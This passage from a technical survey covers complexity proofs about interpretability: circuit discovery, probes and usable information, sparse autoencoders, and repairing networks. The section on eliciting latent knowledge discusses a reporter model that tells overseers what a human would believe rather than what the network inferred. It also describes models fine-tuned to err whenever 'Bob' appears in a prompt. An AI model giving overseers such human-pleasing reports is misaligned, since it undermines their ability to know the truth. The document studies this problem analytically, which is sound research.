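| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | In P | Open | |
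| Find neurons that respond to a concept | In P | Open | |

#W[1] is the counting version of W[1], coW[1] is the version with "yes" and "no" exchanged, and W[2] is a class that contains W[1].

The Σ₂ᵖ bound listed for global necessary circuits applies when the set must intersect every circuit that is sufficient on at least one input. If the set only has to intersect circuits that are sufficient on all inputs, checking whether a circuit is sufficient adds a quantifier, and the natural upper bound is one level higher, Σ₃ᵖ.

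NP-completeness means that an efficient program can translate a local circuit question into a satisfiability problem, and existing solvers can handle many large instances of satisfiability. No efficient translation of this kind exists for the global sufficient circuit problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### Why small circuits are hard to find

The ten-neuron network shows where the hardness comes from. If the pairs are instead AB, BC, CD and DA, the network still has ten neurons and copies its input. But its smallest sufficient circuit has nine neurons, because any three of these pairs involve all four people. So an eight-neuron circuit exists exactly when three of the people all know each other.

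The general construction works for any group of people and any k. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each acquainted pair and an output neuron that gives 1 if at least k(k−1)/2 pair neurons are on. The analyst looks for a circuit of at most k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 neurons that produces the same output on input 1. Two of these neurons are the input and the output, and at least k(k−1)/2 must represent pairs, so at most k can represent people. Since k people form only k(k−1)/2 pairs, every two of them must know each other. Such a group is a clique, and deciding whether a graph contains a clique of size k is NP-complete.

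The behaviour to be explained is simple, since the network only copies one bit. The only difficulty is choosing a part of the network, and knowing the function the network computes doesn't help with that choice.

Finding the circuit is also hard in shallow networks. Every network in this construction has two hidden layers, one input, one output and connection weights of 0 or 1, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. Because the clique problem is W[1]-hard with k as the parameter, no algorithm can confine the exponential growth in running time to the depth, the circuit size or both together if FPT ≠ W[1], as conjectured. Clamping is hard even with a single hidden layer. Limiting the total number of neurons, or depth and width together, does make the problem tractable, but only because an analyst can then try every subset.

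The Σ₂ᵖ-hardness proof for the global problem starts from a list of conditions, each joining three literals with "and", such that every assignment of the variables satisfies at least one condition. The question is whether some k of the conditions are enough to cover every assignment. In the corresponding network, each condition has two neurons of its own, and the output is 1 if any condition holds. An extra neuron receives signals from the neurons for each variable and its negation. Exactly half of these are on for any input, and the extra neuron sets the output to 0 if it receives fewer signals than that. A sufficient circuit can therefore leave out only the neurons for conditions, so a small enough circuit exists exactly when k conditions cover every assignment. The whole network outputs 1 on every input, so finding a smallest circuit can be Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for a constant function.

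### Approximate answers and many answers

A researcher might accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues considered several such relaxations, and their proofs rule out more for some questions than for others.

No polynomial-time scheme can get arbitrarily close to the minimum size of a sufficient circuit unless P = NP. This result doesn't rule out a method that always stays within, say, twice the minimum. For ablation, clamping and patching, no efficient method can guarantee a set within a constant factor of the minimum size, even a factor of 100, unless FPT = W[1]. The same is true for necessary circuits unless P = NP.

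The patching proof, for example, starts from the dominating set problem, which is to choose k people so that everyone else knows at least one of them. In the proof, the network has one hidden neuron per person and produces the target output only if, for every person, patching switches off the neuron of that person or of someone they know. The smallest successful patch therefore has as many neurons as the smallest dominating set has people. An algorithm that approximates the smallest patch would approximate the smallest dominating set equally well, which earlier work had ruled out.

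If a network contains many small sufficient circuits, a crude search might find one. For example, the acquaintance network for ten people who all know each other, with the output neuron still requiring three pairs, has 57 neurons and 120 different sufficient circuits of 8 neurons, one for each trio. Finding one is easy, but a researcher who does so has no grounds for calling it *the* circuit, and another researcher using a different method will probably report a different one. Counting the circuits would show how serious this ambiguity is, but counting them is #P-complete.

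### What is easy

Finding neurons that respond to a concept takes only polynomial time. The analyst supplies a threshold, inputs that contain the concept and inputs that don't. The task is to find at least k neurons whose activations reach the threshold on every input with the concept and on none without it. Neuroscientists sometimes call these gnostic or grandmother neurons. The analyst can test each neuron separately, so there is no need to search over subsets. With 1,024 neurons and 100 inputs of each kind, this takes 200 runs of the network and 204,800 comparisons.

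This is knowledge in the decodable sense, so a neuron might pass even if nothing downstream uses it. The problem stays easy if silencing the neuron must also change the network's behaviour, because the analyst can test each neuron separately. It becomes hard again when the analyst has to find which neurons matter in combination.

Checking robustness is feasible if the region H is small. For 20 suspect neurons there are about a million subsets, and the analyst can test all of them on a given input. For the global version, the network must also have few yes/no inputs.

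Sufficient circuits are easy to find if the researcher accepts much weaker guarantees. In a minimal circuit, every neuron is a breaking point: removing it breaks the behaviour. A *quasi-minimal* circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point. The other neurons may be essential or superfluous.

To find a circuit with a breaking point in a network of 1,024 neurons, we can put the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one at a time. This gives a sequence of 1,025 networks, from the full one to an empty one. The full network produces the right output and the empty one does not, so some removal in the sequence turns a working network into a failing one. The neuron removed at that step is a breaking point of the circuit just before it.

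The analyst can find a break without trying all 1,024 removals. She first tests the network with 512 neurons removed. If it still works, a break lies among the later removals, and if it fails, one lies among the earlier removals. Each test halves the number of removals left to search, so after 10 tests only one is left. If the output fails, recovers and fails again as more neurons are removed, the search still ends at a break, though perhaps not the first one. By comparison, the network has about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ subsets of neurons.

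Adolfi and colleagues' algorithm is this binary search, with any heuristic setting the order of removal. They take for granted that the empty network gives a different output, but when the right output is 0, whether it does depends on convention. The ten-neuron network outputs 0 on input 0 no matter which hidden neurons are missing, so it has a breaking point there only if a network without its output neuron counts as giving a different output.

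The analyst learns little from only ten tests. If the search ends at the 300th removal, the circuit has 725 neurons, and the analyst knows of only one that matters.

The analyst can use more tests to get a better circuit, by removing single neurons in repeated rounds until no single removal leaves the output intact. Every round except the last removes at least one neuron, so 1,024 neurons take at most 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 tests. Every neuron in the resulting circuit is a breaking point. The circuit may still contain a smaller sufficient one, because two neurons can cancel each other out, so that removing either one breaks the behaviour but removing both restores it. The open problem in the table is whether an efficient method can also rule this out when no limit is set on the circuit's size.

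### Explaining a decision by its inputs

An older line of work looks for the inputs, rather than the neurons, that account for a decision. When a bank's network decides on a loan application, a *sufficient reason* is a set of the applicant's answers that guarantees the same decision whatever the other answers are. If the network is a single unit, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find. The analyst ranks the answers by how far changing each one could push the unit's weighted sum towards the opposite decision, then keeps the highest-ranked answers until changing all the rest couldn't reverse the decision.

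In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared multi-layer perceptrons with simpler models on questions of this kind and found the perceptrons harder to explain. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof also uses the acquaintance network, with an input representing each person.

Shahaf Bassan and colleagues extended the comparison to local and global explanations in 2024. A global explanation here is a set of questions on the form that determines the decision for every applicant. Unlike with circuits, the global version need not be harder to find than a reason for a single decision, because it can leave no choice about which questions to include. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves that if every combination of answers is possible, there is exactly one smallest set of questions that suffices.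 It consists of the questions whose answer can change the decision for some applicant.

The proof shows that if two sets of questions are each enough to determine the decision, so is their overlap. It starts with two applicants who give the same answers to the questions in the overlap. A hypothetical third applicant gives the first applicant's answers to the questions in the first set and the second applicant's answers to all the others. Because the first two agree on the overlap, the third also matches the second applicant on the whole second set. All three therefore get the same decision.

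Someone can therefore refute the claim that k questions are enough by naming k + 1 questions and, for each, two applicants who differ only on that question and get different decisions. This short certificate for "no" puts the problem in co-NP, below the second level of the hierarchy. Circuits have no such property. In the network for ten people, two trios with nobody in common give two sufficient circuits that share only the input and output neurons, which do nothing on their own.

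Global questions about inputs are still hard. Simas shows that, for systems described by a logical circuit, checking whether even one input can be removed is co-NP-complete. A small construction makes this plausible. For any formula, we can add a new variable u and build a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true and u is 1. Then u has no effect on the output if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. An input that never matters is an example of an invariance, a change to the input that leaves the output the same. Danielle Ensign and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that various problems of discovering a network's invariances are NP-hard.

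We again have to choose which questions to keep if some combinations of answers can't occur. For example, if everyone with a mortgage also has a bank account and nobody else does, either question can replace the other. Simas proves that choosing a small sufficient set is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete, when logical circuits describe both the system and the set of possible inputs.

These results concern which inputs a fixed system needs and do not settle whether a smaller network could replace it. The closest result is the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of global sufficient circuits, which covers smaller networks made by deleting neurons but not ones with new weights.

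### Do the proofs explain misleading circuits?

Experimenters have reported circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour on the test inputs but fail on others. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their theorems partly explain these "interpretability illusions", because global circuits are harder to find than local ones and practical methods therefore end up with local ones. They apply the argument to the automated circuit discovery algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, which goes through a network's components and removes each one that has little effect on the behaviour. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some useful properties of better circuits.

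The explanation gets the order of causes partly wrong. Suppose a group of neurons makes the bank's network refuse anyone with an open bankruptcy, and a researcher looks for a circuit using 1,000 applicants who have none. The smallest circuit that matches the network on all 1,000 leaves the group out, because it never affects their results. Even a computer with unlimited time would return that circuit, so it fails on bankrupt applicants because of the inputs the researcher chose.

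An example from Simas shows the same gap. A digit classifier receives an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. The smallest set of blocks that preserves every prediction has 11 blocks on 510 distinct held-out inputs, but 15 on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations. Both numbers are exact minima, so the gap is not due to a failed search. The example is only an analogy for neural circuits, because it concerns inputs rather than circuit components, the classifier is built from decision trees, and many of the 4.3 billion combinations presumably look nothing like a digit.

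Complexity matters once a researcher tries to fix the failures of local circuits by requiring a circuit to agree with the full network on every input. Finding a small circuit is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and even checking a proposed one requires deciding whether two networks are equivalent. These theorems help explain why nobody runs the global search, but they are less useful for explaining why a particular local circuit fails.

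The argument about automated discovery has a gap too. The theorems prove hardness for minimal circuits below a given size, but Conmy's algorithm takes no size limit, and the complexity of finding minimal circuits of any size is open. The repeated-removal procedure also shows that a polynomial-time method can guarantee far more than one breaking point. Quasi-minimality is what such algorithms guarantee in the worst case, and they may well do better on most networks.

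We also don't know whether trained networks resemble the hard instances. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the experimental evidence is against it. Much of the evidence they cite consists of the same unfaithful and inconsistent circuits that the theory is supposed to explain, so it can't count as independent support. A better test would give more computing time to one search method and a wider range of inputs to another. Extra time should help if hardness is the main cause of the illusions, but the wider range should help more if the bank example is typical.

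### From perceptrons to transformers

The proofs cover circuits made of individual neurons in multi-layer perceptrons. Transformers consist mainly of perceptrons and attention layers, and Adolfi and colleagues conclude that their results bear on neuron-level circuit discovery in transformers too. This seems right for the hardness results, because a method that works on every transformer must also work on those whose attention layers contribute nothing, and such a transformer is essentially a perceptron.

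Researchers who study language models often use coarser parts, such as whole attention heads and perceptron blocks. GPT-2 small, which many circuit studies use, has 144 heads and 12 blocks. These 156 parts have about 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets, too many to try one by one, but the theorems don't rule out a faster search. Their constructions need a separate neuron for each person or condition, so it would take another proof to establish whether the problem is as hard when each removable part is a large block.

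The results showing that a problem is easy transfer more readily. Binary search for a breaking point needs only an ordered list of parts and a way to run the model without some of them. For the 156 parts of GPT-2 small, the search takes at most 8 tests on a given text, provided that removing all the parts eliminates the behaviour.

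## Proofs about decoding features and facts from activations

An analyst can quickly test whether any single neuron responds to a concept, but many concepts have no neuron of their own, so researchers try to decode them from the vector of a whole layer's activations. Knowledge here means what someone can decode, whether or not the network's answers depend on it. A vector can fully determine the answer to a question even if no one can compute that answer from it in a reasonable time.

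### A layer that stores a product of two primes

Suppose a network receives two prime numbers of 300 digits each, and one of its layers holds only their product. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the layer determines both inputs. A probe that reads this layer and outputs the smaller prime has to factor a 600-digit number. No publicly known method can do that in a feasible time on existing computers.

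If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, more training data would not help. The experimenter can easily make millions of labelled examples by choosing primes and multiplying them, but a probe of practical size trained on them would still fail on nearly all new products. This limit rests on a cryptographic assumption, like those behind obfuscation, rather than on NP-hardness, because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard.

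One layer earlier, the network represents the two primes separately, and a probe can read off the smaller one. Multiplying the primes makes them infeasible to recover, even though the product still determines them.

### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, is the same in both layers. It assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that depends on what the reader can compute.

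Let V be the set of probes that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. A probe sees an activation x and assigns a probability to each possible value of the fact y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. The definitions are then:

- H(Y) is the lowest average loss that any probe in V achieves without seeing the activation.
- H(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any probe in V achieves when it sees the activation.
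- The usable information from X to Y is H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible function. It is never negative, because V must let the reader ignore the activation.

For example, suppose two units a and b are independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the fact y is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Together the units determine y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Neither unit alone gives any information about y, and the best linear probe predicts 50% every time, so the information usable by linear probes is 0. A probe with two ReLU units can compute ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), which equals y, so the information usable by such probes is the full 1 bit.

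If the network's next layer computes the same expression, a linear probe on that layer also recovers the full bit. Processing can therefore create usable information, although it can never increase Shannon's measure. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which determines the plain text when the public key is known. A program that processes language still predicts the message's topic far better after decryption. They also point out that usable information can be asymmetric, since two primes provide a lot of it about their product but the product provides very little about the primes.

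A failed probe is therefore evidence that probes of that kind cannot extract the fact from that layer, but it does not show that the network fails to represent the fact. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise observes that a representation can carry high total information about a fact in a strongly non-linear form that leaves little of it usable. The conclusion about the probes can be quite firm, since Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples with a known margin of error, as long as the family of probes is simple enough.

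A successful probe may have computed a fact itself instead of reading it from the activations. For example, if a layer holds the number 15 and a probe outputs 3 and 5, the probe did the factoring. In the extreme case, a layer holds a copy of the input text and the probe is a second language model, which can decode any fact it can work out from the text. A fairer test compares how well the same kind of probe does with the activations and with the input alone. The conditional version of usable information fits this comparison because it measures what one source adds beyond another. Even a clear gain from the activations does not show that the network uses the fact.

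### Splitting an activation into features

Probes look for a concept that the researcher has already chosen. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a network's concepts without such a list. They rest on the *linear representation hypothesis*, according to which an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. In symbols,

y = D s.

Here y is the activation, a list of d numbers. The matrix D is the *dictionary*, and each of its m columns is the direction of one feature. The *code* s lists the strengths of the m features, and at most k of these strengths are nonzero. Finding s is the *sparse coding* problem.

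Networks seem to represent more features (m) than they have dimensions (d), which researchers call superposition. Many codes can then produce the same activation. For example, with feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) could be the first feature at strength 3 plus the second at strength 4, or the third alone at strength 5. Analysts prefer the code with the fewest active features.

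Finding that code is NP-hard in general. *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (Natarajan, 1995) studies the version in which D s only has to come within a given distance of y. A covering puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose y consists of six 1s and each feature direction has 1s in three places and 0s elsewhere. Two features can produce y only if their triples cover all six places without overlapping, as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} do. With 3n places, n features are enough exactly when some n of the available triples cover every place once. Deciding whether such triples exist is NP-complete.

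The strengths in this puzzle are all 0 or 1, so requiring non-negative strengths, as autoencoders with ReLU units do, does not make the task easier. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019) extended the hardness proofs to non-negative strengths in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*. Small instances can still be solved exactly. In *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, Jokar and Pfetsch (2007) looked for exact solutions with branch-and-cut, a search method that discards large groups of candidates at once.

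Researchers who study a trained network also do not know the dictionary, so they collect many activations and look for a dictionary that gives all of them codes with as few active features as possible. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that this is NP-hard even when there are only as many features as dimensions. In that case, the hard part is choosing the dictionary, because once a suitable one is fixed, every activation has exactly one code, which linear algebra finds quickly. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, also proved NP-hardness, using a different reduction from a graph-cutting problem.

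Tillmann's theorems also cover approximate answers. For a known dictionary with d dimensions, no efficient method can always stay within a factor slightly below ln d of the smallest number of active features, unless P = NP. For dictionary learning, efficient methods can't guarantee even a larger factor, but the proof requires the stronger assumption that some problems in NP take more than quasi-polynomial time, which grows only a little faster than polynomial time.

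Dictionary learning is trivial if the dictionary can have as many features as there are activations in the data. Each activation can then be its own feature, so every code has a single active entry. Such a dictionary is maximally sparse but doesn't explain the activations, so sparsity alone is poor evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own concepts.

### When the sparsest code is easy to find

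The hard instances rely on features that overlap heavily. Let every direction have length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap between two of them, meaning the absolute value of their inner product. David Donoho and Michael Elad, among others, showed in the early 2000s that efficient methods find the sparsest code exactly if the number of active features k satisfies

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

For μ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 5.5, so the guarantee covers at most 5 active features.

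The formula follows from bounding the interference between features. Suppose every active feature has strength 1, and each feature's score is its inner product with the activation. With 5 active features, each active feature scores at least 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 and each inactive feature scores at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so a threshold of 0.55 separates them. With 6 active features, these bounds become 0.5 and 0.6, so a threshold may no longer separate them.

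A threshold alone can fail when features have unequal strengths. If one active feature has strength 1 and another 0.05, an inactive feature may have an inner product of 0.1, more than the weaker active one. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* instead picks the feature with the largest inner product, refits the strengths of all features picked so far, subtracts their contribution and repeats on what is left. The same calculation shows that every pick is correct as long as k satisfies the condition.

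The guarantee is conservative. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be much below 1/√d. In a model with 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, so the formula covers at most 32 active features even with the best arrangement of directions. Compressed sensing gives a better guarantee for random directions, where a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough to efficiently recover every code with k active features.

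That result requires a non-linear decoder. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear probes need on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions to read every feature accurately for every such code. Roughly, k interfering features can all push a probe in the same direction, so each overlap must be about k times smaller than the allowed error, and overlaps shrink only with the square root of the number of dimensions, d. Storing features linearly is therefore a weaker condition than making them linearly readable, although researchers often treat the two as the same. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a non-linear output to each probe helps little.

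*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates these formulas for a million features with 100 active at once. With the unknown constants set to 1, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical transformer has 4,096. In the paper's simulations, non-linear recovery began to work at a constant of about 2, which gives about 1,840 dimensions, still below the transformer's 4,096.

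A linear probe that only has to work on typical inputs needs fewer dimensions than one that must work on every input. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, assumes randomly drawn feature directions and shows that, for any particular set of active features, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log m is enough with high probability. Much of the interference cancels because its signs vary. The constants matter here too. For a million features, no noise, a tolerated error of ½ in each strength and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's bound is about 3,100 dimensions with 20 active features and 15,300 with 100, though fewer may work.

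### Why a one-pass encoder misses features

A *sparse autoencoder* learns a dictionary and an encoder that finds codes. The standard encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds biases and applies a ReLU or a similar rule. This takes one pass, whereas sparse coding methods solve a new optimisation problem for each activation. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the *amortisation gap*, because training the encoder takes the place of a separate search for each activation. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return the best code for each activation.

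Three features in a plane are enough to make every one-pass encoder fail. In this example, the feature directions are at 0°, 120° and 240°, strengths must be positive, and at most two features can be active at once. Every activation then has exactly one code, made from the directions on either side of it. Feature 1 is active for all activations less than 120° from its direction, which is two thirds of the plane. But a ReLU unit is on in a half-plane, whatever its weights and bias, so it must be wrong about whether feature 1 is active for some activations.

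If an activation has feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.2, an encoder whose weights equal the feature directions computes weighted sums of 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6 for the three features. It therefore outputs feature 1 at strength 0.9 and misses feature 2. *Matching pursuit*, a simpler relative of the stepwise method above, starts the same way but then subtracts 0.9 times feature 1 from the activation. The remainder's inner products with features 2 and 3 are 0.15 and −0.15, so the second step picks feature 2. Further steps raise the strengths from 0.9 and 0.15 towards the correct 1 and 0.2.

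O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder that applies a ReLU to a linear map cannot recover every code exactly if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that exact recovery is possible.

The proof is by contradiction. If such an encoder existed, the weighted sum for unit i would have to be 1 when feature i is active alone at strength 1. The sum would still have to be 1 when feature j is also active, so j would contribute nothing to it. The same holds for every pair of features, so the encoder would separate all N of them without interference. This is impossible by linear algebra, because the activation has fewer than N dimensions.

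This theorem does not rely on any complexity assumption. It concerns whether one kind of encoder can give exact answers on all codes. O'Neill and colleagues note that the theorem is compatible with earlier results in which one-pass encoders succeed on most codes from a random distribution. It does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

An experiment measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 known features, 3 active at a time, in 8 dimensions. Each method's score was the average correlation between true and recovered feature strengths, where 1 is perfect. With the true dictionary supplied, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and sparse coding, which optimises each code separately, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10%.

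They also trained three encoders, each with 16,896 features, on the 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small. A language model then explained 500 features from each encoder, and a second instance of the model used the explanations to predict where the features would be active.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Median score of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
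| Standard, one pass | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| One extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19, ignoring tiny values | about 0.6 |

The iterative method, which should benefit most from its extra computation, had the highest error, though it also used the fewest features. O'Neill and colleagues attribute its results to an unoptimised implementation. The experiment is good evidence that a richer encoder can help on a language model, but it cannot show how many features the standard encoder misses, because GPT-2's true codes are unknown.

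Others have since built iterative search into the autoencoder itself. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps as the encoder, and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that users can change the number of steps after training. Vompa's alternative revises all feature strengths at each step and keeps only the largest. He finds that matching pursuit's stepwise subtraction works better on language models, where a few strong features dominate each activation, and that the difference shrinks on image models, where feature strengths are more even. This fits the calculation above, in which strong features hide weak ones.

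More accurate decoding is slower. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries with restricted connections. In the paper's sparse setting, the features chosen by the encoder and by orthogonal matching pursuit overlapped by about 82%. Refitting the strengths lowered the relative error by 0.024 but made processing 2.6 times slower. For an ordinary dense dictionary, the encoder was about 11,000 times faster than the pursuit.

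Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the main problem with sparse autoencoders is the dictionary they learn, not the encoder. In simulations with 50 to 10,000 features, a slow method given the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size. The same method did little better than the autoencoders' own encoders when it used the dictionaries the autoencoders had learned. Many of the learned directions were wrong, which also hurt the autoencoders on new combinations of features. A classical dictionary-learning method did well up to about 500 features, but its score fell to around 0.3 by 10,000.

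This broadly agrees with the theory, since codes are easy to find for a known dictionary with small overlaps, while learning the dictionary is NP-hard. But the failures shouldn't be blamed on NP-hardness, because a shortage of data can cause similar ones. With 100 features, about 1,000 training examples raised the classical method's score from roughly 0.5 to 0.98.

The differences are small on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text tasks on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Average accuracy was 95.8% with codes from the classical method, 94.6% with codes from a sparse autoencoder and 95.6% with the raw activations.

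A more powerful encoder, like a powerful probe, may find features that the network itself never uses. A neuron in the next layer also works in one pass, so it cannot isolate a feature that only a step-by-step search can find. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations result from many rounds of computation, and that there is no reason to expect a simple encoder to match that computation. Vompa adds that transformers can in principle carry out iterative decoding over several layers. This does not show that trained models do so, and the importance of what a one-pass encoder misses depends on whether they do.

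### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network may hold knowledge that no person can check from the outside. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with a network that predicts what a security camera will show in a room containing a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the predicted video still shows the diamond, although the network may internally represent that it is gone.

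The aim is to train a *reporter*, a model that reads the network's activations and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. Those answers fit both a reporter that translates what the network has inferred and one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree when the video deceives people, which is when it is most useful to learn what the network has inferred.

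If both reporters answer all 10,000 training questions correctly, even unlimited computing power would not provide a way to choose between them based on those answers. More questions of the same sort would not help. Questions about tampered cameras would, but only if people found out what had really happened, and a reporter could then imitate these better-informed people instead.

Developers can try to break the tie by preferring the reporter that needs less computation. This works if translating takes less computation than predicting human beliefs. But translating may well take more, since the network might represent the room in terms far from human concepts, while the person's reasoning is just "I can see a diamond". Developers would then pick the wrong reporter. In an extreme case, translation could be infeasible, as it is for the layer that stores only a product of two primes.

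Nobody has proved that translation takes this much computation for trained networks. The later layers use any fact that affects the network's output within a single run, but translating that fact into an answer to a person's question could still take much more computation, because the layers may use it in a different form. For example, a layer could compare the stored product with a fixed number and change the output accordingly, without making the prime factors any easier to read.

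Experiments suggest that translation sometimes takes very little computation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually still recovered the correct answer when the model's output was wrong. The researchers knew the answers and had planted the errors, so the result is better evidence of how much computation translation takes than of how to choose a reporter when nobody can check its answers.

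Christiano has also argued for a more modest goal. In a talk abstract on an event page by Gerlach, he writes that succeeding in only the most "straightforward" cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows, would already go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely. Translation is less likely to require a lot of computation in such cases, but the tie can remain, because a fact may be simple for the network to represent and still be invisible on camera.

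## Proofs about changing a network without breaking the rest of it

An analyst may want to change a network after finding the weights behind a fact, or after a verifier finds a counterexample to a safety rule. Editing involves two senses of knowledge, because the editor changes identifiable weights but judges the result by the network's answers.

### Repairing a network on every input

In Wurm's repair problem, the editor may change at most k weights to make the network map every input in a region A to an output in a region B.

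The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if each new weight must come from a finite grid, because a proposed repair is short and checking it is an ordinary verification problem. If the weights can be any real numbers, the upper bound is **∃∀ℝ**, the class of problems that ask whether there are real numbers such that given polynomial equations and inequalities hold for all further real numbers.

Wurm only conjectures that repair is complete for these classes. Cohen and Stricman (2022) present this as fact in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, where they state in passing that the problem is complete for the second level of the hierarchy.

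Weaker lower bounds are easy to prove. When k = 0, the editor cannot change anything, so the problem is to decide whether the network already has the property, which is co-NP-hard. Choosing the weights is also hard, even for a single input. Suppose the input is fixed at 1 and feeds four units through weights that are currently 0 but can each be changed to 1. These units feed the output through fixed weights of 14, 23, 31 and 52, and the output must be 75. The editor has to find which of the fixed weights add up to 75 (23 and 52). Deciding whether any subset of a list of numbers adds up to a target is NP-complete, so grid repair is NP-hard even for a network without ReLUs.

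Cohen and Stricman addressed the full question by giving the "there is, for all" formula to a solver for logic and arithmetic. They repaired ReLU networks with up to a few hundred parameters. The formula contains products of unknowns, so the solver relies on an algorithm whose running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

Keeping an edit small does not by itself protect the rest of the network's behaviour. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that changing even one weight can affect the output everywhere. In an example from *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021), the smallest change that corrects a misclassified point is raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02, but this also makes the network misclassify the point (100, 20), which it had classified correctly.

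To guarantee that an edit preserves certain behaviour, an editor must include that behaviour in the property being verified. One way is to compare the edited network with a frozen copy of the original and require their outputs to differ by at most 0.01 on every input in a region that the edit should not affect. This requirement is itself a "for all" statement over inputs, and checking it is close to checking whether two networks are equivalent.

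### What happens when weights are the unknowns

Verifying a ReLU network is easy once it is fixed which units are on, because the remaining problem is linear. This fails when weights in two layers are unknown, because the output can then contain products of unknowns. For example, if a network has one hidden unit with positive incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, its output on the input 1 is u·v.

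Suppose the editor wants an output of 6. Both (u, v) = (2, 3) and (3, 2) work, but their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25. The midpoint of any two solutions to a system of linear inequalities is also a solution, so no such system describes the set of successful edits. Holding the on/off pattern fixed doesn't help, because the unit is on at all three points.

Wurm shows how much these products matter by removing the ReLUs. If every unit outputs its weighted sum, the network computes a linear map, and questions such as reachability and equivalence are in P. If each weight can vary within its own small range, however, deciding whether some choice of weights and some permitted input produce an output in B is ∃ℝ-complete.

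The proof starts from systems of equations whose unknowns lie between ½ and 2. Each equation states either that two unknowns add up to a third or that two unknowns multiply to 1. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is ∃ℝ-complete. A small example is

z · z = 1,  z + y = x,  x · y = 1.

The first equation gives z = 1, so y = x − 1 and x(x − 1) = 1. The only solution in the permitted range is x = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 and y ≈ 0.618.

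The equations can be turned into a network whose input is fixed at 1. Three uncertain weights carry this input to three units, which output x, y and z. The equation z + y = x is a linear condition on outputs, so it can be part of the definition of B. For x · y = 1, the network uses a fourth uncertain weight, q, on two connections. One carries the input to a unit that outputs q, and the other carries x to a unit that outputs q · x. Requiring the first output to equal y and the second to equal 1 enforces the equation. A fifth uncertain weight does the same for z · z = 1. Some setting of the five weights puts the output in B exactly when the equations have a solution.

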